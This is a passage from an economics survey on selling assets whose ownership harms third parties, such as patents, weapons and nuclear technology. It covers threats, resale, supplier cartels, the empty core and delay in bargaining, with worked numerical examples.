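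The seller makes a sale with a negative joint value in about 5% of all cases, or roughly one sale in eight. In about 34% of cases, the seller keeps the asset even though some sale would have had a positive joint value. The two mistakes have different causes, which we can see by looking at what other sellers would achieve in the same example.

| Seller | Average joint value |
|---|---|
| Wants efficiency and knows valuations and harms | 0.283 |
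| Wants efficiency but can learn only valuations | 0.208 |
| Wants revenue and can learn only valuations | 0.167 |

A public-spirited seller that could learn only valuations would sell whenever the higher valuation was above 1/2, the average harm. It would correctly sell to the buyer with a valuation of 0.7, whom a revenue-maximizing seller would turn away, but it would still sell to the dangerous buyer with a valuation of 0.8 because it couldn't observe the harm. In this example, ignorance of the harm causes a larger loss than the pursuit of revenue, 0.075 compared with 0.042.

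If harm is tied to valuation, the bad sales can disappear. When each buyer's harm is half its valuation, every sale has a positive joint value. A revenue-seeking seller with two buyers then sets a threshold of 2/3, so its only error is selling too little. Real cases probably lie in between, and Jehiel and colleagues expect many to also combine private knowledge of harms suffered and harms caused.

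### Why efficiency is generally out of reach

Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the problem extends beyond harms that a buyer knows it would cause. If a party knows something that matters to others but not to itself, no rules can guarantee both honest reports and an efficient outcome, because the party wants the same outcome whatever that information is. Efficiency is usually still impossible when everything a party knows also affects its own payoff, if it knows several separate things, such as its fixed and marginal costs. The rules would have to make the party weigh these pieces of information against each other exactly as efficiency requires, which happens only by coincidence or in special cases, such as when nobody's information affects anyone else's payoff. If each party knows only one thing, efficient rules can exist under a reasonable condition. The impossibility result assumes that the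 parties' information is statistically independent. If it isn't, a seller might check one report against another, but the known schemes for doing so may require unlimited payments.

### When the threat changes who gets the asset

In the two-buyer example, every buyer loses the same amount by refusing, so the threat raises the fee without changing who wins. Figueroa and Skreta (2007), in *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design*, analyze the case where that loss depends on the buyer's private information. In their example, a small developer has a technology that it cannot use but one large firm can. The technology is worth $500,000 − $500,000c to the firm, where c is a measure of the firm's costs. Only the firm knows c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

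Without a threat, the developer does best by asking for $250,000. The firm accepts half the time, so the developer earns $125,000 on average. The rest of the time, the technology goes unused.

Now suppose that the developer could also release the technology as open source. This would give the firm $100,000 − $1,000,000c, which is a benefit if its costs are very low and a loss otherwise. The best threat is a coin toss: if the firm refuses to buy, the developer keeps the technology with probability one half and releases it with probability one half. Refusing is then worth $50,000 − $500,000c to the firm. The gap between owning the technology and refusing it is

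($500,000 − $500,000c) − ($50,000 − $500,000c) = $450,000

whatever the firm's costs are. The private information cancels out, so the developer can ask for $450,000 and the firm always accepts. The threat is also credible, because the developer earns nothing from either alternative and has no reason to avoid the coin toss.

The sale is now efficient, because the technology always reaches the firm that can use it. But the firm is on average $200,000 worse off than if the developer had kept the technology, whereas the plain offer left it $62,500 better off. The example assumes that ownership by the firm is best for consumers and producers together, which is far from obvious when the alternative is open-source release.

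If open-sourcing cost the firm a flat $100,000 instead, the developer could charge the firm $100,000 not to open-source the technology and still offer to sell it for $250,000. The developer would earn $225,000 on average, but the firm would again buy only half the time.

A different threat can lead to too many sales. In another example from the same paper, two firms compete for an advertising slot. A firm with cost c gains 1 − c from the slot and loses 2c if its rival gets it. German broadcasters made a similar threat during a football World Cup. They offered advertising slots by category, so a brewer knew that a slot it turned down would go to another brewer.

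If the seller sells at all, it should choose the firm with the higher cost, because firms with high costs have the most to fear. If H is the higher cost and L the lower, the joint value of the sale is 1 − H − 2L, so the seller should sell only if H + 2L is at most 1.

| Threat against a firm that refuses | The seller sells if H + 2L is at most |
|---|---|
| Keep the slot | 1/2 |
| Give it to the rival | 2 |
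| Efficient rule, for comparison | 1 |

With costs of 0.8 and 0.5, for instance, H + 2L is 1.8, and the seller sells under the harsher threat even though the joint value is −0.8. Firms with a lot to fear would benefit most if the seller withheld the slot, but the seller cannot tell which firms those are, so it has to set its terms for firms with little to fear. It therefore captures too little of the benefit of withholding the slot and withholds it too rarely.

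Figueroa and Skreta argue that such overselling cannot occur if a buyer loses the same amount by refusing, whatever its private information. This is right in their model, where each buyer has only one piece of private information. In the 107/96 example, every buyer also loses the same amount by refusing, but the seller still sells to the buyer with a valuation of 0.8 and a harm of 0.95, because the harm is a second piece of private information and the seller knows only its average. A regulator who finds overselling therefore needs to know whether the threat or the seller's ignorance of the harm caused it, since banning threats would prevent only the overselling that threats cause.

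### Selling several units

If the seller knows how buyers affect one another and only their valuations are private, it can use these effects directly to decide which buyers to favour. Aseff and Chade (2008), in *An optimal auction with identity-dependent externalities*, derive the optimal auction for several identical units when each buyer wants one. A buyer's chance of getting a unit rises with the benefits it brings to others and the benefits it receives from them. The outcome may still be inefficient.

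Aseff and Chade apply this to a shopping mall, where the developer must allocate and price space for large anchor stores and smaller shops. They find that the common practice of dealing with the stores in sequence is best only if the externalities are large enough. The mall is an easier case than a weapon because the developer can see which stores draw customers, while a weapon's seller may have only the buyer's word about how the buyer will behave.

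### Asking people who know the buyer

A seller who cannot trust what a buyer says about itself could ask the buyer's neighbours. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) analyses this approach for a good whose owner benefits everyone else, such as a promotion that improves a whole team's results. Each person knows their own valuation and those of their contacts. The organiser wants to give the good to whoever values it most but cannot use payments. The rules must also be robust, meaning they succeed whatever people believe about what they cannot observe and about one another's beliefs.

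With two people who know each other's valuations, the organiser can destroy part of the good when both claim to deserve it. If the good is indivisible, the shares can be chances of getting it. Suppose the valuations are 0.9 and 0.6, and each person enjoys half the value that the other gets. If both claim to be the better candidate, each receives a third and the organiser destroys the rest. Given that the other makes a claim, the two compare these payoffs:

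| Person's valuation | Payoff from also claiming | Payoff from conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The better candidate claims the good and the other concedes, so nothing is destroyed in the end. If both concede, nobody gets anything, so the better candidate has a reason to claim the good regardless of what the other does.

For larger groups, Makihara proves that robust rules exist if and only if at least two people know everyone's valuation. One isn't enough, because everyone else then has somebody they can't observe. If they believe that person is the best candidate and will get the good anyway, they have no reason to correct a false ranking of the people they do know. One fully informed person is enough under a weaker standard, which rules out reports that can never help the person making them and might hurt them.

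If nobody knows everyone, the organiser can give the good to the best candidate in the largest group where two members know all the others. If that group contains 15 of a community's 20 members, the recipient is at worst the sixth-best candidate overall.

These results depend on people wanting much the same thing as the organiser. If the organiser instead wants the greatest total benefit, and people differ in how much they gain from others' success, robust rules exist only if everyone knows everyone. The method would also be hard to extend to a weapon or a rival's patent. It works because people who don't get the good would still rather somebody had it than have it destroyed, but people harmed by a sale would prefer that it were destroyed.

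## Checking commitment, resale and rival suppliers

The sales described so far assume that the seller does what it announced, that the buyer keeps the asset, and that nobody else can supply one like it. All three assumptions often fail, so they need checking before anyone relies on a design.

### Threats the seller would not carry out

Jehiel and Moldovanu acknowledge that charging the losers takes "unrealistically strong commitment power", because the seller typically threatens to do things it would not want to do when the time came. Checking a threat means removing the party that refuses and working out whom the seller would then sell to.

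In the scheme that collected 18 from A, B and C, the threat to sell to B if A refuses fails this check, because C would outbid B and A would lose only 2 instead of 3. The threat against C fails in the same way, because B would outbid A. The threat against B is believable, since A really would outbid C. The seller's revenue therefore depends on what the parties expect after a refusal:

| What happens if one party refuses | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total |
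|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its most feared holder gets the asset | 1 | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| The other two bid in an auction | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| All three bid in an auction | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |

In the second row the seller still needs some commitment, because it has to turn away a party that changes its mind. If A were about to win at 9, B would come back and offer more. In the third row the seller lets everyone back in, and B would win at about 13. The seller can still collect 15 by offering all three a better deal than that auction. The 15 is the 13 it would earn from the auction plus the 2 of joint value gained by giving the asset to C instead of B.

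So only 3 of the 18 depends on threats that are not credible. The patent example gives more extreme results. With the larger improvement, if firm 1 refuses to pay, firm 3 will offer up to 239.1 and firm 2 no more than 173.4, so the seller would carry out its threat to sell to firm 3. With the smaller improvement, either rival can safely refuse to pay if it expects the other to outbid firm 3. The seller can get at most 60.9 from one of them, instead of 121.9 from both.

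Entry fees also depend on the seller's commitment. In the example where the seller earned 107/96, each of the two buyers paid a fee of 3/8 because refusing would have given the other the asset for free. But once one buyer has refused, the seller would rather charge the other the reserve price of 3/4. If both buyers expect this, a buyer with the lowest valuation that still enters can win only when the other stays out, and it then gains at most 1/4, less than the fee. So neither buyer enters, and the seller earns nothing.

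Jehiel and Moldovanu point to a 2003 study by Isabelle Brocas of an auction with harms in which the seller has no credible threats. Some buyers then stay out, and the seller has to trade off the reserve price against the entry fee, since both drive buyers away. With the two buyers above, a reserve of 0.5 keeps out any buyer who values the asset below 0.5, and so does a reserve of 0.3 combined with a fee of 0.1. Either way the seller earns about 0.54. With no fee and no reserve it earns 5/6, which is about a quarter less than it could earn with a credible threat. Brocas also discusses conditions under which a seller without threats can turn away few buyers and still earn a lot.

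Weak commitment is a problem for auctions more generally. *Auctions with Frictions* (Lauermann and Wolinsky, 2025) models sales in which the seller pays to recruit bidders, bidding is costly and the seller's commitment is limited. In their model, outcomes are often inefficient and markets sometimes unravel.

### Destroying the asset

A promise not to sell also needs checking, because a seller who is paid to keep the asset, as in Jehiel and colleagues, can still sell it later. If firms 1 and 2 pay 346.9 to stop firm 3 from getting the larger improvement, firm 3 will still offer up to 239.1 for it the next day. Without commitment, the seller would accept, so firms 1 and 2 would be unwise to pay.

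Destroying the asset removes the temptation. Lu (2006), in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, allows the seller to do this, either when the asset is unsold or as a threat. In a later version, Lu (2007), in *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design*, works out when it pays. The seller's own possession of the asset may harm the buyers, as North Korea's nuclear weapons threaten its neighbours. If no sale is worthwhile, the seller should destroy the asset when

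total harm to the buyers if the seller keeps it > value to the seller of keeping it + cost of destroying it

Suppose keeping a weapon is worth 2 to the seller, destroying it costs 1, and the buyers would lose a total of 5 if the seller kept it. Together they would pay up to 5 to have it destroyed, which at most leaves the seller with 4 after the cost, twice what it gets by keeping the weapon. The more the buyers would be harmed, the more the seller can earn. Lu thinks this helps explain why North Korea tries to convince other countries that its weapons are very powerful.

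Payers may also care whether the seller receives money. South Korea might welcome other countries' payments to North Korea because they would reduce the burden of supporting it, while the United States might not want to strengthen the regime. In Lu's model, destruction is more likely when payers benefit from the seller receiving money, because they are willing to pay more to have the asset destroyed.

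Lu still assumes that the seller follows its announced rules. Without that assumption, destroying the asset makes a promise not to sell believable only if the payers can verify the destruction and the seller cannot make or obtain another copy. Until the asset is destroyed, the payers must also hold back more money than the cost of destruction plus whatever the seller could get by keeping or selling the asset.

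A missile can meet these conditions, but a patent can't, because it makes the invention public, and giving up the patent would let firm 3 use the process for free. Firms 1 and 2 could instead pay the owner every year for as long as it sells to nobody. At an interest rate of 5%, a sale for 239.1 is worth about 12 a year, so an annual payment above that would give the owner a reason to keep its promise not to sell.

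Threatening to destroy the asset works against a party that benefits no matter who holds it, since that party's worst outcome is that nobody does. But a seller who destroys the asset loses whatever the other parties would have paid, so the threatened party has good reason to doubt the threat unless the others were offering very little.

### When the buyer can resell

Even if the seller keeps its word, the buyer may resell the asset. Suppose C has bought the asset in the first example and has one chance to resell it. A would pay up to 12. At that price, C would end with 8 after subtracting the harm of 4 it suffers from A's ownership, compared with 5 if it keeps the asset. B would lose 8, but the resale doesn't require B's consent. The asset would end up with A, the only buyer whose ownership has a negative joint value, even though B would have paid the seller 8, mostly to prevent that outcome.

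Jehiel and Moldovanu (1999), in *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, study what happens when owners can resell repeatedly. In each round, the current owner can propose a deal to any parties it chooses, naming a new owner and the payments. If one of those parties refuses, the round is lost. Nobody can make binding promises about later rounds. When a deadline arrives, whoever has the asset uses it. In their survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu illustrate this with four firms, whose payoffs before any payments are:

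| Who uses the asset | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Firm 4 | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | −1 | 10.1 | −1 | −2 | 6.1 |
| Firm 3 | −2 | 0 | 9 | −1 | 6.0 |
| Firm 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 7 | 6.0 |

Firm 1 is the efficient holder. To find out who will actually use the asset, we start with the last round before the deadline. If firm 1 has the asset then, it sells to firm 2, because keeping the asset is worth 6.5, while selling it brings in 10.1 minus a harm of 1, or 9.1.

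Firms 3 and 4 together lose 3 from this sale, more than the 2.6 that firm 1 gains. They would be willing to pay firm 1 to keep the asset, but firm 1 can't make them pay. If it asked for money and they refused, the round would end with firm 1 still holding the asset, which is what they want.

Every other owner also sells in the last round:

| Owner | Sells to | Payments it receives | Its final payoff | Its payoff if it kept the asset |
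|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | Firm 2 | 10.1 from firm 2 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| Firm 2 | Firm 3 | 10 from firm 3, 1 from firm 4 | 11 | 10.1 |
| Firm 3 | Firm 2 | 10.1 from firm 2, 1 from firm 1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Firm 4 | Firm 3 | 10 from firm 3 | 9 | 7 |

Firm 4 contributes to firm 2's sale because it loses 2 if firm 2 uses the asset and only 1 if firm 3 does. Firm 1 contributes to firm 3's sale for a similar reason. (The survey has firm 4 selling to firm 2, which doesn't fit its printed payoffs, but the final result is the same.)

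With two rounds left, firms 1 and 3 cannot gain by selling early, so they wait and sell to firm 2 in the last round. If firm 2 waited, it would sell to firm 3 in the last round and end with 11. It does slightly better by selling to firm 1 immediately for 11.1 and buying the asset back for 10.1. Firm 1 agrees because it would lose 2 if firm 3 used the asset, while reselling in the last round gives it 9.1 before subtracting the 11.1 it pays. Firm 4 can also sell to firm 1 for 11.1, and firm 1 again sells to firm 2.

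So with two rounds left, firm 2 ends up using the asset whoever owns it. Adding more rounds changes nothing, because no owner can gain from an extra sale. As in the Coase theorem, the first owner doesn't affect who finally uses the asset, but here the final user isn't the efficient one. The first owner does affect who gets the money, since firm 1 ends with 9.1 if it owns the asset at the start and with −2 if another firm does.

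A government that sold the asset to firm 1 would therefore achieve nothing unless it also controlled resale. The loss in this example is small, 0.4 out of 6.5, but in the first example a single resale by C reduced the joint value from 4 to −1. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest allocating the asset well at first and then restricting resale, as spectrum auctions have done by forbidding it. A restriction also has to cover other ways of passing on the asset, such as smuggling advanced chips or renting them out.

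### Who has to consent

Jehiel and Moldovanu report that the outcome is efficient if every party can veto any change of ownership. To sell to firm 2, firm 1 would then have to compensate firms 3 and 4 for their combined loss of 3. It would gain only 2.6 from the sale, so it keeps the asset. If firm 2 owned the asset at the start, firm 1 would pay up to 7.5 for it, and firms 3 and 4 would contribute up to 1 and 2 respectively towards the sale. These payments total up to 10.5, more than the 10.1 firm 2 gets from using the asset, so firm 2 would sell.

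The veto works by making an owner count everyone's losses when it considers a sale. In the example, everybody knows how large those losses are. In practice, a party with a veto could claim a large loss and hold out for money. Someone would also have to decide who is affected enough to have a veto.

Gomes and Jehiel (2004), in *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, let bargaining continue without a deadline and allow any party to make proposals. Parties receive payoffs in every period and can agree on immediate changes, but not on what they will do later. If they are patient, the starting point again has no effect in the long run. But the outcome can be inefficient, or the parties may never settle on one.

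An example about voting shows how this happens. Three legislators choose among four policies, any two of them can change the policy, and each is equally likely to make the next proposal. Their payoffs in each period are:

| Policy | Legislator 1 | Legislator 2 | Legislator 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| c | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| d | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

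All three legislators prefer d to every other policy, and if they care mostly about the present, they adopt it and keep it. If they are patient, legislators 1 and 2 could gain by moving to a and then charging legislator 3, who gets nothing under a, for returning to d. The return adds 2.3 to the total, and there is a two-thirds chance that legislator 1 or 2 makes the proposal and captures this gain. Together they could expect about 4.0, compared with 3.2 if they stayed at d. Every pair has the same incentive, so the policy moves among a, b and c, and sufficiently patient legislators never return to d.

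Gomes and Jehiel prove that patient parties will reach an efficient state and stay there if leaving it requires the consent of everyone the move would hurt. Requiring unanimity to leave d would meet this condition. Firm 1's ownership in the resale example doesn't meet it, because firms 1 and 2 can agree on a sale that hurts firms 3 and 4. The outcome would also be efficient if the parties could write long-term contracts. Gomes and Jehiel conclude that when such contracts are impossible, the rules about who must consent matter more than the starting point.

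### A second supplier

Controlling what happens to one asset does little good if a buyer can get a similar one elsewhere. Suppose a second inventor owns a process as good as the larger improvement in the patent example. The first inventor can't insist on a high price or strict conditions, and can't threaten firm 1 with a sale to firm 3, because firm 3 can get an equivalent process from the second inventor.

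Paying for a promise to withhold the process becomes much more expensive because firms 1 and 2 would have to pay both inventors. Once one inventor has agreed not to sell, the other is the only supplier and could charge firm 3 up to 239.1. Each inventor will therefore want at least that much, so the two promises would cost at least 478.2 in total. Firms 1 and 2 would lose only 346.9 if firm 3 got the improvement, so they would do better not to pay.

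The market for nuclear technology provides evidence of how rival suppliers behave. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) traces the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 plants for enrichment or reprocessing, the two processes that produce material for bombs. Buyers can play suppliers off against each other to get lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions of use. A larger reactor, for example, produces more spent fuel from which the buyer can extract plutonium. A supplier that insists on strict safeguards risks losing the contract to one that doesn't. Even a supplier negotiating alone with a buyer knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

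Suppliers can try to act as a single seller by forming a cartel. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union began working together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology and tightened the terms for reactors. Gheorghe describes such a cartel as one whose members agree not to sell the most dangerous technology except in special cases, and put the same conditions on everything else. Ideally these conditions include inspections of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, even those it built itself. Members also share information, and any member can block a sale.

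Ten states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2014. Seven did so by 1974, two more by 1990, and only North Korea after that. One of the ten, South Africa, gave its weapons up. The timing fits Gheorghe's argument that competition among suppliers spreads nuclear weapons and supplier cartels slow the spread. But ten cases is a small sample, and the first state to build a bomb, the United States, had no market to buy from. The study also does not examine why states want nuclear weapons, so weaker demand could explain part of the slowdown.

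The sales records support the argument more directly. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the cartel began, and suppliers then sold mostly reactors under safeguards. This is fairly good evidence that the cartel changed what suppliers sold, but weaker evidence of how many bombs it prevented.

Cartels also don't stop every transfer. Some suppliers stay outside because they can earn more there, and smuggling networks helped Pakistan and North Korea build nuclear weapons. Gheorghe argues that cartels depend on the great powers, which are strong enough to discipline suppliers but find it hard to cooperate when they are intense rivals or when there are several of them. Gheorghe therefore predicts that nuclear weapons will spread faster as power becomes less concentrated in the United States.

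Great powers that cannot form a cartel may sell the technology themselves, which gives them some control over its use and a better view of the buyer's intentions. This can be sensible if the buyer would otherwise get the same technology on looser terms. The harm from the sale is then only the difference in harm between the two deals, and the sale may even reduce harm. But any supplier can use this argument to justify a sale, even if its rivals would have refused, so the argument needs good evidence that another supplier was ready to sell.

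## Negotiating instead of auctioning: side payments, coalitions and delay

Most of the sales described so far follow rules that the seller announces, but the parties can also negotiate. Anyone who fears a sale can then pay the seller not to make it or pay the buyer to withdraw, and can ask other likely losers to share the cost.

### The case for letting the parties bargain

The argument for letting the parties negotiate is Ronald Coase's theorem that free bargaining leads to the outcome with the highest joint value. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) list its modern conditions in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*: property rights are well defined and enforced, everyone has complete information, and negotiation costs nothing. If the parties are about to settle on an outcome with a lower joint value, someone can propose the better one, with payments that divide the difference so that everyone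 gains by accepting.

In the ordinary auction, buyer B won at about 13, and the payoffs were −3 for A, −5 for B and −3 for C. Without a designed mechanism or any threats, the buyers and the seller could instead agree that C gets the asset and that A pays the seller 0.5, B pays 5.5 and C pays 7.5. The seller would receive 13.5, and each buyer would also be 0.5 better off than in the auction.

Medema (2020), surveying the literature on the theorem, remarks that some economists accept versions of it that others consider demonstrably false. One weak point is the assumption that everyone will agree to a deal if everyone would gain from it. The seller and A could trade with each other and leave out the other two, and they may prefer that to any deal that suits all four.

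### Agreements that no group would abandon

An outcome specifies who gets the asset and who pays whom. The core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on, meaning that no group's members could make a different deal among themselves that leaves each of them better off, whatever the others do in response. A group that includes the seller can leave the asset with the seller or give it to another member. Because the seller cannot force the asset on anyone, all the buyers together can refuse to buy, which gives them a total payoff of zero.

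With A, B and C, the core is empty. The four parties have at most 4 to share, the joint value of a sale to C. The seller and A can get 10 by trading with each other, so any agreement they would accept must give them at least 10, which leaves B and C with a total of −6 or less. The seller and B can get 8, which leaves A and C with −4 or less. The seller and C can get 5, which leaves A and B with −1 or less. These limits add up to −11 and count each buyer twice, so the three buyers would have to accept a total of −5.5 or less, but they can get zero by refusing to buy.

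Jehiel and Moldovanu prove a general result in *Strategic Nonparticipation*. They assume that nobody benefits from another party's ownership and that at least one buyer values the asset. Write H_i for the total harm that buyer i would do to the other buyers. The proof looks for a stable outcome and narrows down what it could be:

1. The seller cannot keep the asset. If no money changes hands, the seller and a buyer who values the asset gain by trading. If the buyers pay the seller not to sell, they gain by jointly refusing to buy and keeping their money. If they pay only each other, one of the payers could offer the seller a smaller sum instead.
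2. So some buyer i gets the asset, at a price p. The other buyers neither pay nor receive anything. Together they can refuse to pay, and if one of them received money, the rest could drop it from the deal and share the savings.
3. The price is at least H_i. Otherwise the other buyers would offer the seller more than p not to sell.
4. The price is at most v_i − H_i. Otherwise the other buyers would offer i more than its profit, v_i − p, not to buy.
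5. The price is at least as high as the best offer from any rival coalition, meaning a group of other buyers that wants one of its own members to have the asset.

The third and fourth steps leave room for a price only if v_i is at least twice H_i. The harm counts twice because the losers can spend the same money on bribing either the seller or the buyer, and one price has to make both bribes too expensive. If a rival coalition wants its member j to have the asset, the most it can offer is

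v_j + h_ij + the sum of (h_ik − h_jk) over its other members k

and v_i − H_i must be at least as large as this. (The condition printed in the paper compares the offer with v_i alone, which is too weak for the proof.) A sale can be efficient when v_i is only just above H_i, so many efficient sales are unstable.

### A cycle of deals over the patent

The three-firm patent example fails the test in both versions. If firm 3's cost falls to 35, the firm gains 51.6 but would need to gain about 244 to pass. If its cost falls to 25, it gains 239.1 but would need about 694. Firms 1 and 2 pass the first part of the test because their ownership harms nobody, but they gain nothing from the patent, and the seller could always do better with firm 3.

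No improvement would be large enough. If a process reduced firm 3's cost to zero, firm 3 would gain 1,200 and its rivals would lose 800. The sale would be efficient for the three firms, but the rivals could still offer either side up to 800 to stop it.

One cycle of deals, for the version in which firm 3's cost falls to 25, looks like this:

| Deal | Seller | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
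| Firm 3 buys the patent for 150 | 150 | −173.4 | −173.4 | 89.1 |
| Firms 1 and 2 each pay the seller 125 not to sell | 250 | −125 | −125 | 0 |
| All three firms refuse to buy, and firms 1 and 2 each pay firm 3 25 | 0 | −25 | −25 | 50 |
| Firm 3 buys the patent for 150 | 150 | −173.4 | −173.4 | 89.1 |

At each step, everyone who joins the new deal gains. The seller and firms 1 and 2 prefer the second deal to a sale. The three firms then prefer a deal that excludes the seller. Finally, the seller tempts firm 3 away with the original offer, which returns the talks to their starting point.

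The cycle depends on every deal remaining open to a better offer. If the first deal signed were binding, the talks would end there, and whether firm 3 got the patent would depend on who signed first. The cycle also requires that the buyers can make agreements with each other, which the scheme that collected 346.9 for withholding this patent did not allow. The rule that a seller cannot force the asset on a buyer matters for the proof, but in this example the core would be empty even without it.

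Competition law would probably forbid the third deal, in which rivals pay a firm to stay out of date, and that changes which agreements are stable. Jehiel and Moldovanu describe an ascending auction, designed by Ranger, whose outcome is always in a "core" that doesn't let bidders compensate one another. The true core, which allows such payments, is often empty. Without them, firm 3 in the patent example would have no reason to join a boycott, and the second deal could survive. Ranger's result is therefore useful where the authorities can actually prevent side payments among bidders. It is of little use for governments bargaining over a weapon, since they can pay each other as they like.

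Coalitions may not form even when they are legal and have an obvious benefit. When South Korea was choosing a supplier of high-speed trains, the German and French governments urged Siemens and GEC-Alsthom to form a joint venture, which would have weakened the competition and let them share the profit. Both firms refused and kept bidding separately.

The empty core is an old objection to Coase. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen described two polluting factories and a laundry whose combined earnings would be higher if the factories closed. When the factories were not liable for the damage, the core was empty. *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem* (Vind 1992) reports their conclusion that nobody can prove the Coase theorem in such a case. Coase replied in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* that the example had not changed his views. Ellingsen and Paltseva side with Coase on the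 logic because failing to predict an outcome is different from predicting a bad one, which seems right. Four parties may well sign the efficient agreement, but an empty core means that efficiency cannot be taken for granted and that the result will depend on the order of offers and on who can make binding promises.

### Waiting although everything is known

Predicting the outcome of bargaining requires specifying who can make offers and when. In *Negative Externalities May Cause Delay in Negotiation*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (1995) give the seller a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the seller meets one randomly chosen buyer and either names a price or waits. If the buyer accepts, the negotiation ends. If the last round passes without a sale, nobody gets the asset and everyone's payoff is zero. All parties know all the valuations and harms.

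With numbers in place of their variables, suppose buyers 1 and 2 each value the asset at 11 and would each lose 1 if the other got it. Buyer 3 values it at 10 and would harm each of them by 10, but doesn't care if either of them gets it. The solution starts from the last round and works backwards:

| Rounds left, counting this one | Buyer 1's expected loss if it refuses | Most that buyer 1 will pay | Seller's expected revenue from waiting | The seller will sell to |
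|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 0 | Anyone |
| 2 | 3.67 | 14.67 | 10.67 | Buyer 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 13.78 | 13.33 | Buyer 1 or 2 |
| 4 or more | 2.19 | 13.19 | 13.63 | Nobody |

Buyer 2's figures are the same as buyer 1's. In the last round a refusal means that nobody gets the asset, so each buyer will pay just its valuation, and the seller accepts whatever it can get. With two rounds left, a buyer that refuses risks a rival getting the asset in the next round. The seller is equally likely to meet each of the three buyers in that round, so buyer 1 expects to lose a third of 1 plus a third of 10, or 3.67. It will pay up to 14.67 to avoid this, which is its valuation of 11 plus the expected loss.

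With more rounds left, buyer 2 has more time to meet the seller and buy the asset, which would lower buyer 1's payoff by only 1. This makes buyer 1 less willing to pay, and the same reasoning applies to buyer 2. Each hopes that the other will buy the asset and keep it from buyer 3. With four or more rounds left, the seller earns more by waiting until the threat of a sale to buyer 3 is closer, so in a negotiation of a thousand rounds, no sale takes place in the first 997.

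The wait itself doesn't reduce anyone's payoff in this version, but the outcome is still inefficient. The seller has a 1 in 27 chance of meeting buyer 3 in each of the last three rounds and selling to it, which gives a joint value of −10 instead of 10. A mediator who shortened the talks to three rounds would bring the sale forward without changing anyone's expected payoff, but with only one round, buyer 3 would get the asset a third of the time.

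Without a deadline, something else must make the threat to sell to buyer 3 urgent. If the parties are impatient, a seller will not wait for a very distant deadline, because the eventual price would be worth too little today. *Cyclical Delay in Bargaining with Externalities* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1995) studies negotiations with no deadline. Long periods of waiting may alternate with short periods in which a sale can happen when the buyer's ownership harms the losers. When it benefits them, there is no delay under the fairly simple strategies the paper considers, although delay can occur if there is a deadline.

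Delay isn't inevitable. In the version with a deadline, the seller in a long negotiation nearly always either waits until the last few rounds or makes acceptable offers to one particular buyer in almost every round. With only two buyers there is no delay, and the asset goes to the buyer whose ownership gives the two the higher joint value. With three, the favoured buyer may not be the one whose ownership gives the highest joint value. In one of the paper's examples, all three buyers value the asset equally. Buyer 3's ownership would harm nobody, buyer 1's would harm buyer 2 by 1, and buyer 2's would harm buyer 1 by 4. In a long negotiation the asset almost certainly goes to buyer 1, who will pay more than buyer 3 to keep it from buyer 2.

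### Separate offers to each party

A seller with several units often deals with each customer separately. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, analyses a seller that publicly commits to one offer for each party, which the parties then accept or reject at the same time. Each will pay up to the difference between its payoff if it accepts and its payoff if it alone refuses. So

seller's profit = total value to everyone − the sum of what each party would get by refusing

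The seller can raise its profit by increasing the total value or by making refusal worse. If what others buy doesn't affect refusers, only the total value matters and the outcome is efficient. The seller tends to sell too much if sales hurt refusers and too little if sales help them.

For example, suppose two firms each earn 10 without a new process. If one gets a licence, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both get one, each earns 8. The firms and the seller together do best with no licences at all. But the seller can charge each firm 4 for a licence, because a firm that refuses while its rival accepts will earn only 4. It sells both licences and earns 8, and the firms' profits after paying fall from 10 each to 4 each. (Consumers may gain from the competition, and Segal points out that "efficient" here covers only the parties to the contracts.)

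Now suppose two countries could each buy a course of pest control that costs the seller 5 to supply. Each course is worth 4 to the country that buys it and 4 to its neighbour, so both purchases are worthwhile. But a country that refuses still benefits from its neighbour's purchase, so it will pay no more than 4 for its own. That is less than the seller's cost, so the seller supplies nothing.

Segal's result applies when total value depends only on the total amount traded, as in these two examples, and when everyone trades in the same increments. It doesn't directly cover a single asset with identity-dependent harms. It also gives the direction of any error but doesn't guarantee that there is one.

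Secret offers can also hurt the supplier, as in this example. Suppose a supplier sells an essential input to two firms, production costs nothing, and the price of the final good is 100 minus total output. The combined profit of the supplier and the firms is highest, at 2,500, when each firm buys 25. Public offers produce this outcome because a firm without the input earns nothing, whatever the other does. If the offers are secret, once firm 1 has paid for its 25, the supplier and firm 2 gain by raising firm 2's purchase to 37.5. Firm 1 expects this and pays less. In Segal's secret-offer equilibrium, each firm buys about 33.3 and total profit falls to about 2,222. The supplier bears the loss, while consumers get more of the product at a lower price.

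### Persuading the losers to join

Parties who fear the same sale could negotiate as a group, but they first have to form one. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that when bargaining is truly voluntary, each party first decides separately whether to take part, and those who do then bargain as Coase described. In their model of a public good, the outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs can upset the efficient outcome.

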